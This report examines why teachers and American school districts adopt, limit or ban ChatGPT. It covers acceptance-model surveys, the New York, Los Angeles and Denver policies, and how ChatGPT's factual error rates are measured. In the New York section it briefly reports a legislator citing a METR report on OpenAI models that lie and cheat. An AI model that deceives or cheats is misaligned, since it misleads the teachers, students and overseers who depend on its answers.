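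Outright refusal is rarer in the interviews, and the reasons for it are mostly different. One Omani teacher stopped using ChatGPT after noticing that they were using it for even minor tasks and thinking less. In the American district, a teacher cut back after reading about AI's water use. Dangol and colleagues attribute reluctance to lack of time, the stigma of "cheating", a preference for familiar methods and concern for the environment. They discuss accuracy and privacy separately, with the limits that teachers set on their use. In 2023, however, some teachers who read about the model's limitations became more determined to keep ChatGPT out of their classes. Still, among teachers willing to be interviewed, worries about wrong answers and data mostly changed how they used AI rather than whether they used it.

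### The technology acceptance model

Most statistical studies of teachers and AI start from the technology acceptance model, which the researcher Fred Davis published in 1989. Dai, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI as a frenemy in teaching*, set out its steps, which run as follows for a teacher who is considering ChatGPT for writing quiz questions:

1. She judges its usefulness, meaning whether it would help her do her job better.
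2. She judges its ease of use, meaning how little effort it would take. A tool that is easy to use also seems more useful, because it saves more time.
3. Both judgements shape her attitude, which is whether she likes the idea of using it.
4. Her attitude and her judgement of usefulness shape her intention to use it. Usefulness counts twice because people will often use a tool they dislike if it does the job.
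5. Her intention leads to actual use, unless something gets in the way, such as a blocked website.

A lack of skills, the most common reason that non-users gave in TALIS, falls under ease of use. The basic model has no separate variable for worry about errors or leaks. Researchers who want to test the effect of such worry add a measure of perceived risk, anxiety or trust, and must choose which part of the model it affects. Expecting errors could make ChatGPT seem less useful, because checking its output takes up the time saved. It could also worsen a teacher's attitude toward the tool, or directly make her less willing to use it even if she still thinks it useful.

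When a study holds usefulness constant, a small coefficient for worry about errors doesn't show that teachers are unconcerned about them. The worry may already have lowered their scores for usefulness.

### How to read a path coefficient

Researchers usually estimate such models with structural equation modelling, which combines several survey questions into one score for each idea and estimates all the links between the ideas at once. Each link gets a path coefficient. When standardised, it shows how many standard deviations higher or lower the outcome score tends to be when the score linked to it is one standard deviation higher, with the other scores used to predict that outcome held constant. (A standard deviation measures how far people typically are from the average.) A coefficient of 0 means no link, and a negative one means that higher scores on one idea go with lower scores on the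 other.

*The impact of coercive, normative, and mimetic Stress on Chinese teachers* (2026) reports a coefficient of 0.41 from usefulness to the intention to continue using generative AI. If two teachers are alike on the other predictors of intention, but one rates AI's usefulness one standard deviation higher, the model predicts that her intention to continue will be 0.41 standard deviations higher. The standard error is 0.07, so the true figure probably lies between about 0.27 and 0.55.

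### Whether worry predicts what teachers intend

Du, Chen and He (2026) provide the most direct test in *Psychological Mechanisms of Generative AI Discontinuance Intention among Chinese K-12 Teachers*. They surveyed 256 Chinese school teachers who had already used generative AI in their work about their intention to use it less or stop. In their model, seeing AI as inaccurate, opaque or a threat to privacy increases anxiety, which raises the intention to stop (0.46). Seeing it as intelligent, adaptable and responsive increases satisfaction, which lowers that intention (−0.32).

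| What the teacher thinks of AI | Link to anxiety | Link to satisfaction | Resulting link to the intention to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| It gives false information | 0.34 | – | 0.16 |
| Its workings are unclear | 0.25 | – | 0.12 |
| It threatens privacy | 0.21 | – | 0.10 |
| It is intelligent | – | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| It adapts to my needs | – | 0.24 | −0.08 |
| It is responsive | – | 0.18 | −0.06 |

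The last column is the product of the links along the route. For false information, 0.34 × 0.46 is about 0.16. A teacher who is one standard deviation more convinced that AI gives false information would therefore score only about 0.15 of a point higher on the intention to stop, which averaged 3.08 on the study's five-point scale. The effect is statistically significant but modest in practice.

The plain correlation between these two scores is 0.49, much larger than the model's figure of 0.16, though either can be correctly quoted from the paper. The model's figure is smaller partly because teachers who think AI is inaccurate also tend to worry about privacy and opacity, and the model estimates the contribution of each worry after accounting for the others. It also includes only the influence that runs through anxiety.

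Du and colleagues stress that, of the three worries, false information had the strongest link to anxiety. That ranking is uncertain, because the 95% intervals for the effects of false information (0.07 to 0.27) and privacy (0.04 to 0.18) on the intention to stop overlap for most of their length. In addition, the privacy questions ask whether the teacher is concerned or uneasy, while those on false information ask whether AI "sometimes" gets things wrong, which a calm and well-informed teacher could agree with.

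The same team also looked for combinations of views that went with a strong intention to stop. They found three. Anxiety was a main element in all three, seeing AI as inaccurate in two, and privacy concern in one. No single view was present in nearly every case, so some teachers want to stop without being especially worried about errors, and others without being especially worried about data.

Dai and colleagues surveyed 287 university teachers in 27 countries and regions between September 2023 and May 2024, with ChatGPT as the example of generative AI. They added risk aversion to the acceptance model. Risk aversion is a general preference for certainty, even when the riskier option would be as good or better on average. It played a significant role in the teachers' adoption decisions. However, this result doesn't isolate concerns about accuracy or privacy, because a cautious person may also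 hold back from ChatGPT for fear of plagiarism, a complaint or looking foolish. How far teachers thought AI could work without them was only weakly linked to their intention to use it. Nearly half of the teachers placed AI on the two lowest of six levels of automation, where the teacher either does everything or gets some help.

Other recent studies leave the three concerns out. The Chinese study with the coefficient of 0.41 explains continued use through usefulness, satisfaction, and pressure from authorities and colleagues. *Exploring K-12 teachers' attitudes and perceptions towards the use of AI applications* (2026), a survey of 494 educators, measured attitudes, usefulness, ease of use and intention. Neither study is evidence that worry about errors or data has no effect. Usefulness often comes out as the strongest factor in such papers, partly because researchers nearly always measure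 it. *Practitioner Voices Summit* (2026) makes a related criticism in its review of the field, that most of this research examines whether teachers will adopt AI and pays little attention to how they judge whether a tool suits their teaching.

### Cause and effect from one questionnaire

The arrows in these models represent causal assumptions that researchers make before they look at the data. Du and colleagues asked all their questions at one sitting, which they acknowledge limits what they can conclude about causes. A teacher who is already anxious about AI may notice its mistakes more, and then the arrow from errors to anxiety should point the other way. A general dislike of new technology could also make all of a teacher's answers more negative. A model with some of its arrows reversed can often fit the same answers just as well.

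The wording of the questions adds to the problem, because one of the three anxiety questions asks whether teachers feel worried when relying on generative AI in their work. Someone who has just said that AI gives unreliable content is quite likely to say yes, so the two answers may be little more than one opinion given twice. The researchers checked whether a single factor dominated the answers and found that it explained only 23.6% of the variation. This is somewhat reassuring, but the test catches only severe cases.

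The questions asked these 256 teachers only what they intended to do, and nobody checked whether they actually stopped using AI. The questions also did not separate planning to stop from planning to use AI less, although teachers in the interviews often stopped using it for one task and kept using it for the rest.

### Experiments that change the tool

Experiments avoid part of this problem. Researchers describe tools to respondents, vary the features one at a time or in planned combinations, and see how respondents' choices change. Because the researchers decide which features each tool has, a respondent's dislike of AI can't be the reason a tool is described as inaccurate.

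Karran, Charland and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,198 students, teachers and parents for *Multi-stakeholder Perspective on Responsible Artificial Intelligence and Acceptability in Education*. Each person read four short scenarios: an AI that helps with grading, one that tailors content to students, one that monitors learning and one that helps boost performance. The researchers set the AI's freedom to act, transparency, ability to explain itself and privacy protection to high or low, giving 16 possible combinations. People then said whether they would use the AI if it were available.

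Acceptance varied a good deal between the groups. The features seemed to affect acceptance mainly by changing whether people thought the AI was good for everyone, fair and trustworthy. In their summary of these results, Karran and colleagues name freedom to act, transparency and explanation but not privacy. Privacy may still have made a difference. They did not vary how often the AI was right.

*Choosing the Future of Learning* does include accuracy, in a discrete choice experiment with 1,705 respondents. Each respondent made 12 choices between educational chatbots that differed on nine features, including accuracy, cost, speed and availability. Someone who picks an accurate paid chatbot over a less accurate free one reveals how much they value accuracy without being asked directly. Accuracy and "subjective norm", meaning what other people think one should use, mattered most, about twice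 as much as cost or speed.

The influence of other people's opinions is consistent with the interviews, where a district's encouragement or a colleague's demonstration often decided the matter. However, the study describes its respondents only as users, so their preferences may differ from those of teachers, and data protection was not one of the nine features. The ranking also depends on the range the researchers offered for each feature. Accuracy would matter more if the tools ran from 60% to 95% correct than if they ran from 90% to 95%. *Which features of AI-based tools are important for students?* (von Garrel and Mayer) reports a similar experiment on AI tools in higher education, with students as respondents.

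Teachers in these experiments never chose between tools that differed in both accuracy and data protection. A study that gave them this choice would be fairly cheap. Teachers would read about two chatbots, one with a lower error rate and the other with a stricter data contract, and say which they would let a class of 14-year-olds use.

### A teacher's own use and permission for students

The statistical models mostly don't cover that last question. They predict whether teachers intend to use AI in their own work, but letting students use it is a different decision with different risks. The university teachers surveyed by Dai and colleagues were more concerned about students' use of generative AI than about their own. When Tan and Subramonyam encouraged teachers to think of new uses for ChatGPT, many stuck to tasks such as lesson plans and parent emails and preferred to avoid having students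 type into it.

The models also tend to leave out the district's power to overrule a teacher's intention. Du and colleagues list institutional policy among the factors that future studies should add.

The science and social studies teacher who strips names from student work has different reasons for limiting his own use of AI and his students' use. He uses ChatGPT and Gemini a few times a week, and his worry about privacy governs what he pastes into them. He lets students use AI while they are practising a skill but not when he wants to know whether they have mastered it, so his rule for them depends on what he is trying to measure. An acceptance survey would count him as a regular user but would not capture that rule.

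## What school systems have decided and the reasons they gave

Teachers can set rules about ChatGPT only within what their school system allows. New York City, Los Angeles and Denver have all restricted students' access to ChatGPT, or to generative AI in general, since the start of 2026. None gave inaccuracy as its main reason, and none cited outages. New York did cite accuracy when it first blocked ChatGPT in January 2023, but it reversed that policy four months later, and its newer rules require staff and students to check for errors. Student data matters more in these decisions, usually because a product must pass a privacy and security review before a school may use it.

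In the table, a "ground" is a reason for restricting the tool, and a "condition" is a requirement that the product or its user must meet.

| Decision | What it did | Main reasons given | Accuracy | Student data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, January 2023 | Blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks | Harm to learning; safety and accuracy of content | Ground | Not mentioned |
| New York, May 2023 | Encouraged schools to explore ChatGPT | Students will live and work with AI | Topic for lessons | Not mentioned |
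| New York, March 2026 | Issued draft rules, mostly for staff | Safe and responsible use | Condition: people check the output | Condition: personal information only in approved tools |
| New York, September 2026 | Barred student-facing generative AI up to grade 8 for a year | Human interaction and hands-on learning | Background remark | Condition: tools pass a review |
| Los Angeles, September 2026 | Barred students from generative AI on district devices | Less screen time; a review of teaching use and safeguards | Not mentioned | Not named separately |
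| Denver, January 2026 | Blocked ChatGPT on school devices and the district network | New group chats and adult content | Not mentioned | Ground, among several |

### New York's block of 2023 and its reversal

On 3 January 2023, New York City's education department confirmed that it had blocked ChatGPT for students and teachers. Its spokesperson, Jenna Lyle, cited harm to learning and "concerns regarding the safety and accuracy of content". She added that quick answers don't build critical thinking or problem-solving skills. Chalkbeat, an American nonprofit news site that covers schools, reported her statement in *NYC education department blocks ChatGPT on school devices, networks*.

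Others soon gave different reasons for the block. Education Week (2023) attributed it to worries about cheating, and David Banks, then the chancellor in charge of the city's schools, mentioned "potential misuse" and concerns from educators. Only Lyle mentioned accuracy.

The block was also less strict than it sounds. ChatGPT was added to a list of restricted websites that included YouTube, Netflix and Roblox, but schools could ask for access and students could still open it at home.

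In *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard*, published on 18 May 2023, New York City schools chancellor David Banks announced that the city was reversing its restrictions on ChatGPT. He wrote that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked both what generative AI could do for teachers and students and students' need to understand it in their working lives. He promised training materials and a collection of examples from schools.

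One of his examples was a middle school in Queens where students asked ChatGPT questions and then researched whether the answers were right. He did not argue that ChatGPT had become more accurate. The errors that had helped to justify the January block were now material for a lesson, which suggests that accuracy had not been the deciding reason for it.

### The traffic-light rules of March 2026

For almost three years the city had no firm rule for all its schools. Many wrote their own policies and many others avoided the subject, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC Chancellor Kamar Samuels pledges stronger AI guardrails* (2026). On 24 March 2026, New York City Public Schools (2026) announced draft guidance and gave the public 45 days to comment on it. The guidance covered AI in general and sorted uses by colour, which BK Reader's *NYC Sets Limits on AI Use For Teachers* lists in detail:

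- Red (forbidden): deciding on placement, discipline or graduation, setting grades, writing special-education plans, monitoring behaviour and counselling.
- Yellow (allowed with care): looking for patterns in student data, translating important messages, adapting materials for students with disabilities, and use by students for research, exploration and creative projects.
- Green (encouraged): exploring lesson ideas, drafting letters, and scheduling.

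The rules addressed accuracy by requiring checks. A qualified linguist had to approve any AI translation of an important message. For routine messages, a school that could not arrange a review had to add a disclaimer that AI had produced the translation. Students needed a teacher's guidance when using AI and had to evaluate its output critically. The rules on data were stricter. Staff could enter personal information only into tools that the city had approved, and no company could sell student data or train AI models on it.

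The city approves tools through the Enterprise Request Management Application (ERMA), a ten-step review created in 2023 that covers data privacy and security. Since December 2024, the city has also required vendors to be open about what their AI does, K-12 Dive reports. Officials conceded that the review did not evaluate algorithmic bias or effectiveness in the classroom, according to Government Technology's *NYC Schools Prohibit AI for Grading, Discipline, IEPs*. As officials described it, a product that gets a fifth of its answers wrong could pass the review.

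The review applied to contracts, so free tools, including the free version of ChatGPT, did not have to go through it, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC releases guidelines for AI in schools*. Naveed Hasan, a member of the education department's Data Privacy Working Group, compared free AI products to TikTok, which he said was unregulated until school networks blocked it. The guidance appears to let a teacher plan a lesson in a free ChatGPT account but not paste in a student's record. Officials had not yet decided whether students could use personal chatbot accounts or how they could use AI for homework.

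Parents also complained that they could not find out which tools the city had approved. The Parent Coalition for Student Privacy says in *Problems with the NYC Dept. of Education's AI Guidance* (2026) that officials refused to name approved products because of non-disclosure agreements with vendors. It calls the review a box-ticking exercise for companies. The coalition was campaigning for a moratorium, so its account of the review is one-sided, but its complaint about secrecy has some support. The city promised a public list in March, but in September it was still directing staff to a portal that requires a school-system login.

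The two sides also disagree about the Data Privacy Working Group's role in shaping the guidance. In its announcement, the city credits the group with helping to develop it, but the coalition says the city did not let the group's members comment before publication. According to a correction to Chalkbeat's article, the group had advised on earlier privacy policies but not on the wording of the AI guidance. The city's outside advisory council, which did inform the guidance, included OpenAI and Google.

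### The protests

A petition for a two-year moratorium grew from about 1,500 signatures in March to nearly 2,000 by 16 April, when campaigners rallied outside City Hall, according to Class Size Matters' *Parents, Teachers, Students and Advocates Rally at City Hall for a Moratorium* (2026). By late May it had more than 3,000. The Panel for Educational Policy, the city's school board, had already rejected contracts for AI products four times, according to Parent Coalition for Student Privacy's *Why we need a moratorium on use of AI* (2026). The city withdrew its plan for an AI-focused high school just before a long panel meeting at which many speakers criticised its AI policies, according to Chalkbeat's *The AI rebellion grows in NYC*.

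By the deadline, the city had received more than 6,000 comments on the draft, 48% from educators and 42% from parents. These shares don't show how many educators wanted a ban. A later count in a Chalkbeat newsletter was nearly 6,500.

Data protection was prominent in the protests. The coalition gave it its own heading among five objections, but mentioned hallucinations in only one sentence under the last, after lost skills, mental health and climate change. It also criticised the city for ignoring chatbots' tendency to agree with the user. Twenty-nine members of the City Council, more than half, signed a letter calling for a two-year moratorium. They objected that the guidance offered no new protection for student data, and cited an April audit in which the state's comptroller found that the school system's policy "does not fully align" with a federal cybersecurity framework. They also raised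 concerns about harm to thinking, creativity and mental health.

Kamar Samuels, chancellor of New York City's schools since January 2026, conceded on 26 May that "we missed the mark". He had expected families to be afraid of AI, but instead he heard anger and a lack of trust in institutions, education technology companies and "our security mechanisms". In July he asked schools to pause software purchases so that the city could check tools for safety and privacy, according to Chalkbeat's *Kamar Samuels asks NYC schools to pause software purchases* (2026).

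### New York's moratorium of September 2026

The city announced its new policy on 2 September, eight days before school started. It bars student-facing generative AI for one year from the programme for two-year-olds up to grade 8. The ban covers nearly 600,000 students, about two-thirds of the school system's enrolment, according to *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026).

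New York City Public Schools keeps generative AI out of the younger grades on the grounds that using it there can interfere with "human interaction and hands-on learning". The city also warns that the technology can be inaccurate or biased and can help students skip thinking they need to do themselves, but this warning appears in its explanation to families of what generative AI is. The city's reason for the restriction would apply even to a chatbot that made no mistakes.

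High schools have more freedom to use AI. Every student must complete two 45-minute lessons on how AI works, data privacy, bias and appropriate use. Career programmes may use AI tools under a teacher's supervision. The city also approved five pilots, for Quill, Edia, Brisk Teaching, Playlab and Intel AI-Ready Schools, with at most 50,000 students in total and five classes per school. Time limits range from 15 minutes a week for Quill, a reading and writing tool, to one class period a week for Intel's programme.

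ChatGPT is not among the five tools in the city's pilots. All five had to pass the ERMA review, and the city's other criteria were about whether students do their own thinking and whether teachers stay in control. The city did not list the accuracy of a tool's answers as a criterion, though it presented its criteria only as examples. Some students in the pilots may still be using a model closely related to ChatGPT, since Brisk Teaching and Playlab sometimes use OpenAI's models.

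Teachers may still use AI for planning and paperwork if the tool has passed the review, which covers data security. They may not use it for grading or decisions about students, and they remain responsible for the accuracy of whatever they produce.

The city promises a broader review of safety standards, evidence of learning and user feedback. In September its review still covered only data privacy and security. A new coalition of educators, parents, students, officials and technology experts is to recommend a longer-term policy in April 2027.

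Only one person quoted in the city's announcement mentioned unpredictable behaviour. State Assemblymember Jo Anne Simon cited a report on OpenAI's models by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, and called confidence in generative AI "tenuous at best". She was referring to AI models that lie and cheat, which is a different concern from a chatbot that goes down during a lesson.

### Los Angeles

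Los Angeles Unified, the second-largest American district, blocked ChatGPT in December 2022, shortly before New York did. *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that its superintendent was considering a more permissive policy by August 2023. In March 2024 the district launched its own AI assistant, Ed, but the project soon collapsed. Before September 2026, students could use approved generative AI tools if they were at least 13, had completed lessons on digital citizenship and had reviewed the district's responsible-use policy, a district spokesperson told K-12 Dive.

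On 2 September 2026, hours after New York's announcement, Los Angeles Unified officials told a school board committee that generative AI was now unavailable to all students on district devices. *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* (Blume, 2026) reports that the news surprised board members. Kelly Gonez had thought the previous year's policy still applied. Nick Melvoin did not object to the moratorium but was uncomfortable that the board had not authorised it.

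Senior administrators acted on their own authority, in the spirit of a unanimous board vote in June to limit students' screen time. The spokesperson gave K-12 Dive a second reason, that the district was reviewing instructional use and safeguards. The reasons are compatible, but neither refers to wrong answers, and only "safeguards" could include data protection. A limit on screen time alone doesn't explain why a 16-year-old who may use a laptop in class may not use a chatbot on it.

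The parents who had pressed the district gave more specific reasons. In April, Sandra Martinez Roe, the mother of a fourth-grader and a member of the group Schools Beyond Screens, told Education Week (2026) that AI was unregulated, "not properly vetted" and still at an early stage. She wanted the money spent on nurses, therapists and teaching assistants.

Teachers can still use AI on district devices during the moratorium. The committee is to give the board its recommendations on student use by the end of the 2026–27 school year.

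### Denver and its neighbours

In 2023, while New York was blocking ChatGPT, Denver Public Schools was exploring it as a teaching tool, according to the trade publication District Administration. Three years later, Denver blocked it because the product was changing.

On 9 January 2026, the district's chief information officer, Richard Charles, told the school community that the district would block ChatGPT on its devices and network from the following week to protect students' "safety and privacy". In *ChatGPT Student Access Blocked Effective Next Week* (Charles, 2026), he objected to two new features. The first was a group chat for up to 20 people, which he linked to cyberbullying, exposure of student data, unmonitored conversations, misconduct and over-reliance on the tool. The second was adult content, which ChatGPT was due to allow from early 2026.

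Charles did not mention accuracy. He recommended Google's Gemini, which he said followed all of the district's safety and privacy rules. Gemini is also a general chatbot that can state falsehoods fluently, so accuracy can hardly explain the choice of Gemini over ChatGPT.

Dependability comes closer to describing the concern, although Charles didn't use the term. A district that considered ChatGPT acceptable in autumn faced a different product in January, with features it hadn't asked for and apparently couldn't switch off. In Chalkbeat's *Denver schools blocking students' access to ChatGPT* (2026), deputy superintendent Tony Smith said that Denver had never explicitly approved ChatGPT for students and that Gemini worked better with the district's monitoring system and data privacy rules. He also feared that AI would weaken students' critical thinking.

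It is less clear whether Denver's teachers could use ChatGPT. Charles wrote that a committee would discuss in late January whether to block it for staff. An official quoted in NewsNation's *Denver Public Schools blocks ChatGPT over safety, data concerns* said that neither students nor staff would have access. By September, Common Sense Privacy's *Why Denver Public Schools Restricted ChatGPT and Scaled Up MagicSchool* said the district had "narrowed" teachers' access.

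Common Sense Privacy awards privacy seals to education companies, and MagicSchool, a classroom AI tool, holds one. A promotional article from Common Sense Privacy reports that Denver tested several platforms, ran a formal tender and trained 1,200 teachers on MagicSchool. To explain the decision to families, a district specialist uses a graphic that compares the privacy ratings of MagicSchool and ChatGPT. The seal has about 200 criteria, covering transparency, security and how a company handles data. The article does not list the accuracy of answers among the areas covered.

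The article also calls MagicSchool the only student-facing AI tool that Denver has approved. That conflicts with Charles's letter and with Axios' *AI tests metro schools' comfort zones* (2026), which reports that Denver gave students monitored access to Gemini, Google's research tool NotebookLM and MagicSchool in the spring. Denver may have changed its list over the summer, or the article may be wrong.

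Blocking ChatGPT doesn't necessarily keep OpenAI's models out of Denver's classrooms. The privacy agreement for one classroom tool, apparently MagicSchool, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Perplexity and Google Gemini among the tool's subcontractors, as quoted in a presentation by the Parent Coalition for Student Privacy.

Other districts near Denver have made similar choices. Boulder Valley blocked ChatGPT for students because of group chats, explicit material and age checks that are easy to evade, according to Government Technology's *Boulder Valley Schools, Colo., Ban ChatGPT for Students*. The district's director of academic services told CBS Colorado that MagicSchool gives teachers full control over what students can use. Littleton blocks AI for students up to grade 8 and allows approved Google tools in high school. Only Cherry Creek's guidelines mention accuracy, in advice on how to "avoid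 spreading misinformation".

OpenAI responded to Boulder Valley's ban by pointing to its free version of ChatGPT for teachers and districts, which it said had education-grade privacy and security. Students cannot use that version, so it did not address the district's objection. CBS Colorado reported that 150,000 teachers and staff were using it at the time, none of them in Colorado.

### Districts that provide ChatGPT, and rules from above

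Districts that provide ChatGPT tend to give it to staff. In Kansas, Wichita Public Schools gave all its educational staff access in April 2023 and then held a summer "ChatGPT camp" to teach them to use it, according to Education Week (2023). Students had no access of their own and could use AI in class only under supervision. This arrangement addresses concerns about accuracy and data without a ban, because an adult sees the answers and controls what goes in, but students get little practice using the tool by themselves.

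Universities are freer to give students accounts, because most of their students are adults. Even so, the University of Colorado delayed ChatGPT access for its students in March 2026, Axios reported.

American school districts get little federal direction on whether to allow ChatGPT in class. In an August 2026 letter, the US Department of Education warned against confusing education technology with consumer technology but said limits on devices should be decided locally, K-12 Dive reports. ChatGPT can be either, since a teenager's personal account is a consumer product and a school-managed account is education technology. The GUARD Act, a Senate bill that cleared a committee in May, would ban AI companions from interacting with children and teenagers. It covers chatbots that act as friends or partners and sets no standard for the accuracy of answers to schoolwork.

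State rules on AI also leave much of the decision to districts. Districts can ignore state guidance, and even a requirement to write a policy, such as Tennessee's, doesn't determine what the policy should be. A district can therefore comply whether it bans ChatGPT or buys it.

The pressure for wider bans comes mainly from unions and campaign groups. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, had long promoted AI for teachers, but in Education International's *Devices down, eyes up, hands on* she proposes keeping student-facing AI out of elementary schools and having educators supervise it everywhere else. In *Welcoming LA Schools' Ban on Student GenAI Use on School Devices* (2026), the campaign group Fairplay renews its call for a five-year ban in all schools before college. *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (Walker, 2026) reports that candidates for Chicago's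 school board have been signing a pledge for a three-year moratorium.

Los Angeles and New York remain exceptions for now. Mills Rodrigo notes that most districts have avoided forbidding AI.

### The arguments over the bans

Some of the people who sought New York's moratorium are teachers. Kyle DeAngelis, who teaches third grade in Harlem, told Mills Rodrigo that he was very pleased with most of the policy, but his coalition still objects to the pilots, the light restrictions on staff and the lack of measures for evaluating tools. Martina Meijer, a fourth-grade teacher, wants high schools included because teenagers may turn to chatbots as free therapy. Neither based their case on chatbots' factual errors.

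Kelly Clancy, founder of the group Parents for AI Caution, argues that the city should have to show why AI is better for her children than a traditional classroom, and that reducing harm is not enough. Much of the dispute is over whether schools must show a benefit before students use a tool, or opponents must show harm before schools restrict it. Very few AI products meet the first standard, but under the second a school could reasonably allow most of them while researchers find out whether they are harmful.

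Shael Polakow-Suransky, a former deputy chancellor who is now president of Bank Street College of Education, described visiting a Bronx class that was using an AI maths tutor to convert fractions to decimals. Many students eventually got the right answer, but few understood what they were doing, and the teacher was too busy fixing technical problems to spend much time with any of them. Few others in the New York debate have described software problems taking up lesson time, but his account covers only one classroom, and the tutor was not ChatGPT.

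Adam Stevens, a history teacher at Brooklyn Tech high school, argued against the 2023 block. He suggested having ChatGPT write a basic essay for a class to critique and improve. He thought students who chase points on a marking scheme will always be tempted to use a chatbot, and that it is better to give them work worth doing. Dan Weisberg, another former deputy chancellor, says AI can help teachers identify students who are far behind and plan their catch-up lessons.

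Janice Jackson, who once ran Chicago's public schools, warns that bans could remove tools that help students with special needs and English learners. New York exempts technology for both groups, which partly addresses her objection. Her objection is stronger for Los Angeles, where the moratorium covers every grade.

In Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained*, Richard Buery, a former deputy mayor who heads the Robin Hood Foundation, criticises New York's policy as a "blanket" ban with no exceptions. He fears that educators will lose tools that quickly generate lessons for parents to use at home and give students faster feedback. This overstates the ban, because teachers can still use AI to write the lessons, but students up to grade 8 can no longer get feedback directly from a chatbot.

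These critics argue that a teacher can manage chatbots' errors, and Wichita's supervision rule is based on a similar assumption. None of the critics claims that chatbots are accurate enough to use without checking.

### Enforcement, motives and students' own phones

Written policies are better evidence of what officials were willing to say than of why they acted. Lyle's statement in January 2023 listed three reasons, and Banks did not add "knee-jerk fear" until May. The September 2026 policy followed a petition, a council letter and thousands of comments, and the city acknowledges that its approach reflects feedback from families and educators. The text does not show how much of the decision came from political pressure and how much from officials' own judgement about young children.

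Documents also give little information about what happens in classrooms. New York is disabling AI features in 38 software products it already uses but did not publish the products' names. It had asked schools how much they used AI but declined to release the results. An official said the AI components of the publisher Houghton Mifflin Harcourt's reading curriculum would be turned off, but the company replied that its elementary reading programme already had no student-facing AI. Chalkbeat found no clear enforcement mechanism. Michael Mulgrew, president of the city's teachers' union, worries that individual educators will have to work out after the fact whether their software complies.

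Klein (2026) writes in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* that generative AI is very difficult to ban technically because companies are adding it to so many digital tools. Gemini, for example, can appear when students search on school Chromebooks. ChatGPT is easier to block because it is a separate website, but students may still find a similar chatbot inside software the school allows.

A block on school devices doesn't cover students' own phones. New York's new policy gives no more detail than the March draft on how teachers should respond to AI use at home, including cheating on essays. Los Angeles has no policy on devices it doesn't own. It can track AI use on a student's own device if the student is logged in to a school account, but it has no record when a student uses ChatGPT on a phone with a personal account.

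## How often ChatGPT is wrong: tests on schoolwork

OpenAI's clearest figures for everyday use date from 2025, when it checked ChatGPT's answers in ordinary users' conversations. About one in five answers from GPT-4o, the main model until that summer, contained a major factual error, compared with about one in twenty from the slower "thinking" version of its successor, GPT-5. The models of late 2026 make even fewer errors, but OpenAI mostly tests them on questions it picked for being difficult, so the newest percentages don't show how often they get homework wrong.

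Mathematics and science exams are closer to schoolwork, though most are far harder than a worksheet. ChatGPT's error rate also depends on how testers count mistakes.

### Four ways to count mistakes

The quickest way to test a chatbot is to give it an exam with an answer key. A program compares each final answer with the key, so testers can mark thousands of answers cheaply and by the same standard. But the program doesn't check the working. A chatbot can reach the right root of a quadratic equation through a wrong step and still get the mark, though a student who wants help needs the steps. Multiple-choice exams also reward lucky guesses. A model that can answer 80% of the questions and guesses the rest from four options will score about 85%.

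A question such as "Why did the Weimar Republic collapse?" has no single right answer, so an expert writes a list of points and someone marks the answer against it. Long answers tend to score higher because they cover more of the list. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company corrects for this in its health tests. On the version for clinicians, it deducts 1.47 points out of 100 for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-5.5's answers averaged 3,818 characters, and the deduction lowered their score from 57.2 to 51.8. GPT-6 Astra scored 64.7 after the deduction. Markers who work from a list can also miss false statements that the list doesn't cover.

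Fact-checking, which means splitting an answer into separate claims and looking each one up, suits questions about facts and sources. OpenAI gives this job to another language model with web access, and reports the share of claims that are false, the share of answers with at least one error, or both. For a reference, the checker has to confirm that the book exists and that it contains what the chatbot attributes to it, because checking only the title would miss a made-up quotation from a real book. The AI checker also makes mistakes, and a web search can't settle what a particular school's textbook teaches.

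Asking the same question several times measures consistency and can catch some errors. Suppose a chatbot is right 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent from one attempt to the next. If a teacher asks three times and trusts an answer that comes up at least twice, the chance of not getting the right answer falls from 10% to 2.8%. (All three are right with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, and exactly two with probability 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.243.) But repetition doesn't help with a mistake the model makes every time, such as a misconception that appears on thousands of websites.

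### How far the error rate has fallen

With each major release, OpenAI publishes a system card, a document on the model's tests and risks. The chart OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives these results for conversations from everyday use, with web search available:

| Model | False claims | Answers with at least one major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
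| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* lists gpt-5-main as the successor to the quick model GPT-4o, and gpt-5-thinking as the successor to o3, which works through a problem before it answers. Answers with a major error were 44% less common with gpt-5-main than with GPT-4o, and 78% less common with gpt-5-thinking than with o3.

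Most teachers who answered the OECD's survey in 2024, or CDT's in the summer of 2025, would have encountered GPT-4o or an older model. The 59% of CDT's teachers who worried about inaccurate information were judging chatbots that made a serious mistake in about one in five answers. Teachers who formed their opinion then and haven't tried ChatGPT since are probably too pessimistic about its accuracy now.

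Minor mistakes are more common than the last two columns suggest. Answers from gpt-5-thinking contained 7.2 correct claims on average, and 4.5% of all its claims were false, or about one false claim for every three answers. Only one answer in twenty had a major error, so most of the false claims must have been minor, though a minor error such as a date that is two years out might still matter to a history teacher.

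Percentages from different system cards can't be read as a trend. Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 Slashes Hallucinations by 40%* reports results from a later card, based on thousands of prompts that mirror real conversations. The share of answers with a major error was 5.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, 8.8% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 7.3% for GPT-5 Thinking. From the earlier chart to this one, GPT-5 Thinking's share of answers with a major error rose from 4.8% to 7.3%, while its share of false claims fell from 4.5% to 1.1%. A change in the test is a much likelier explanation than a change in the model.

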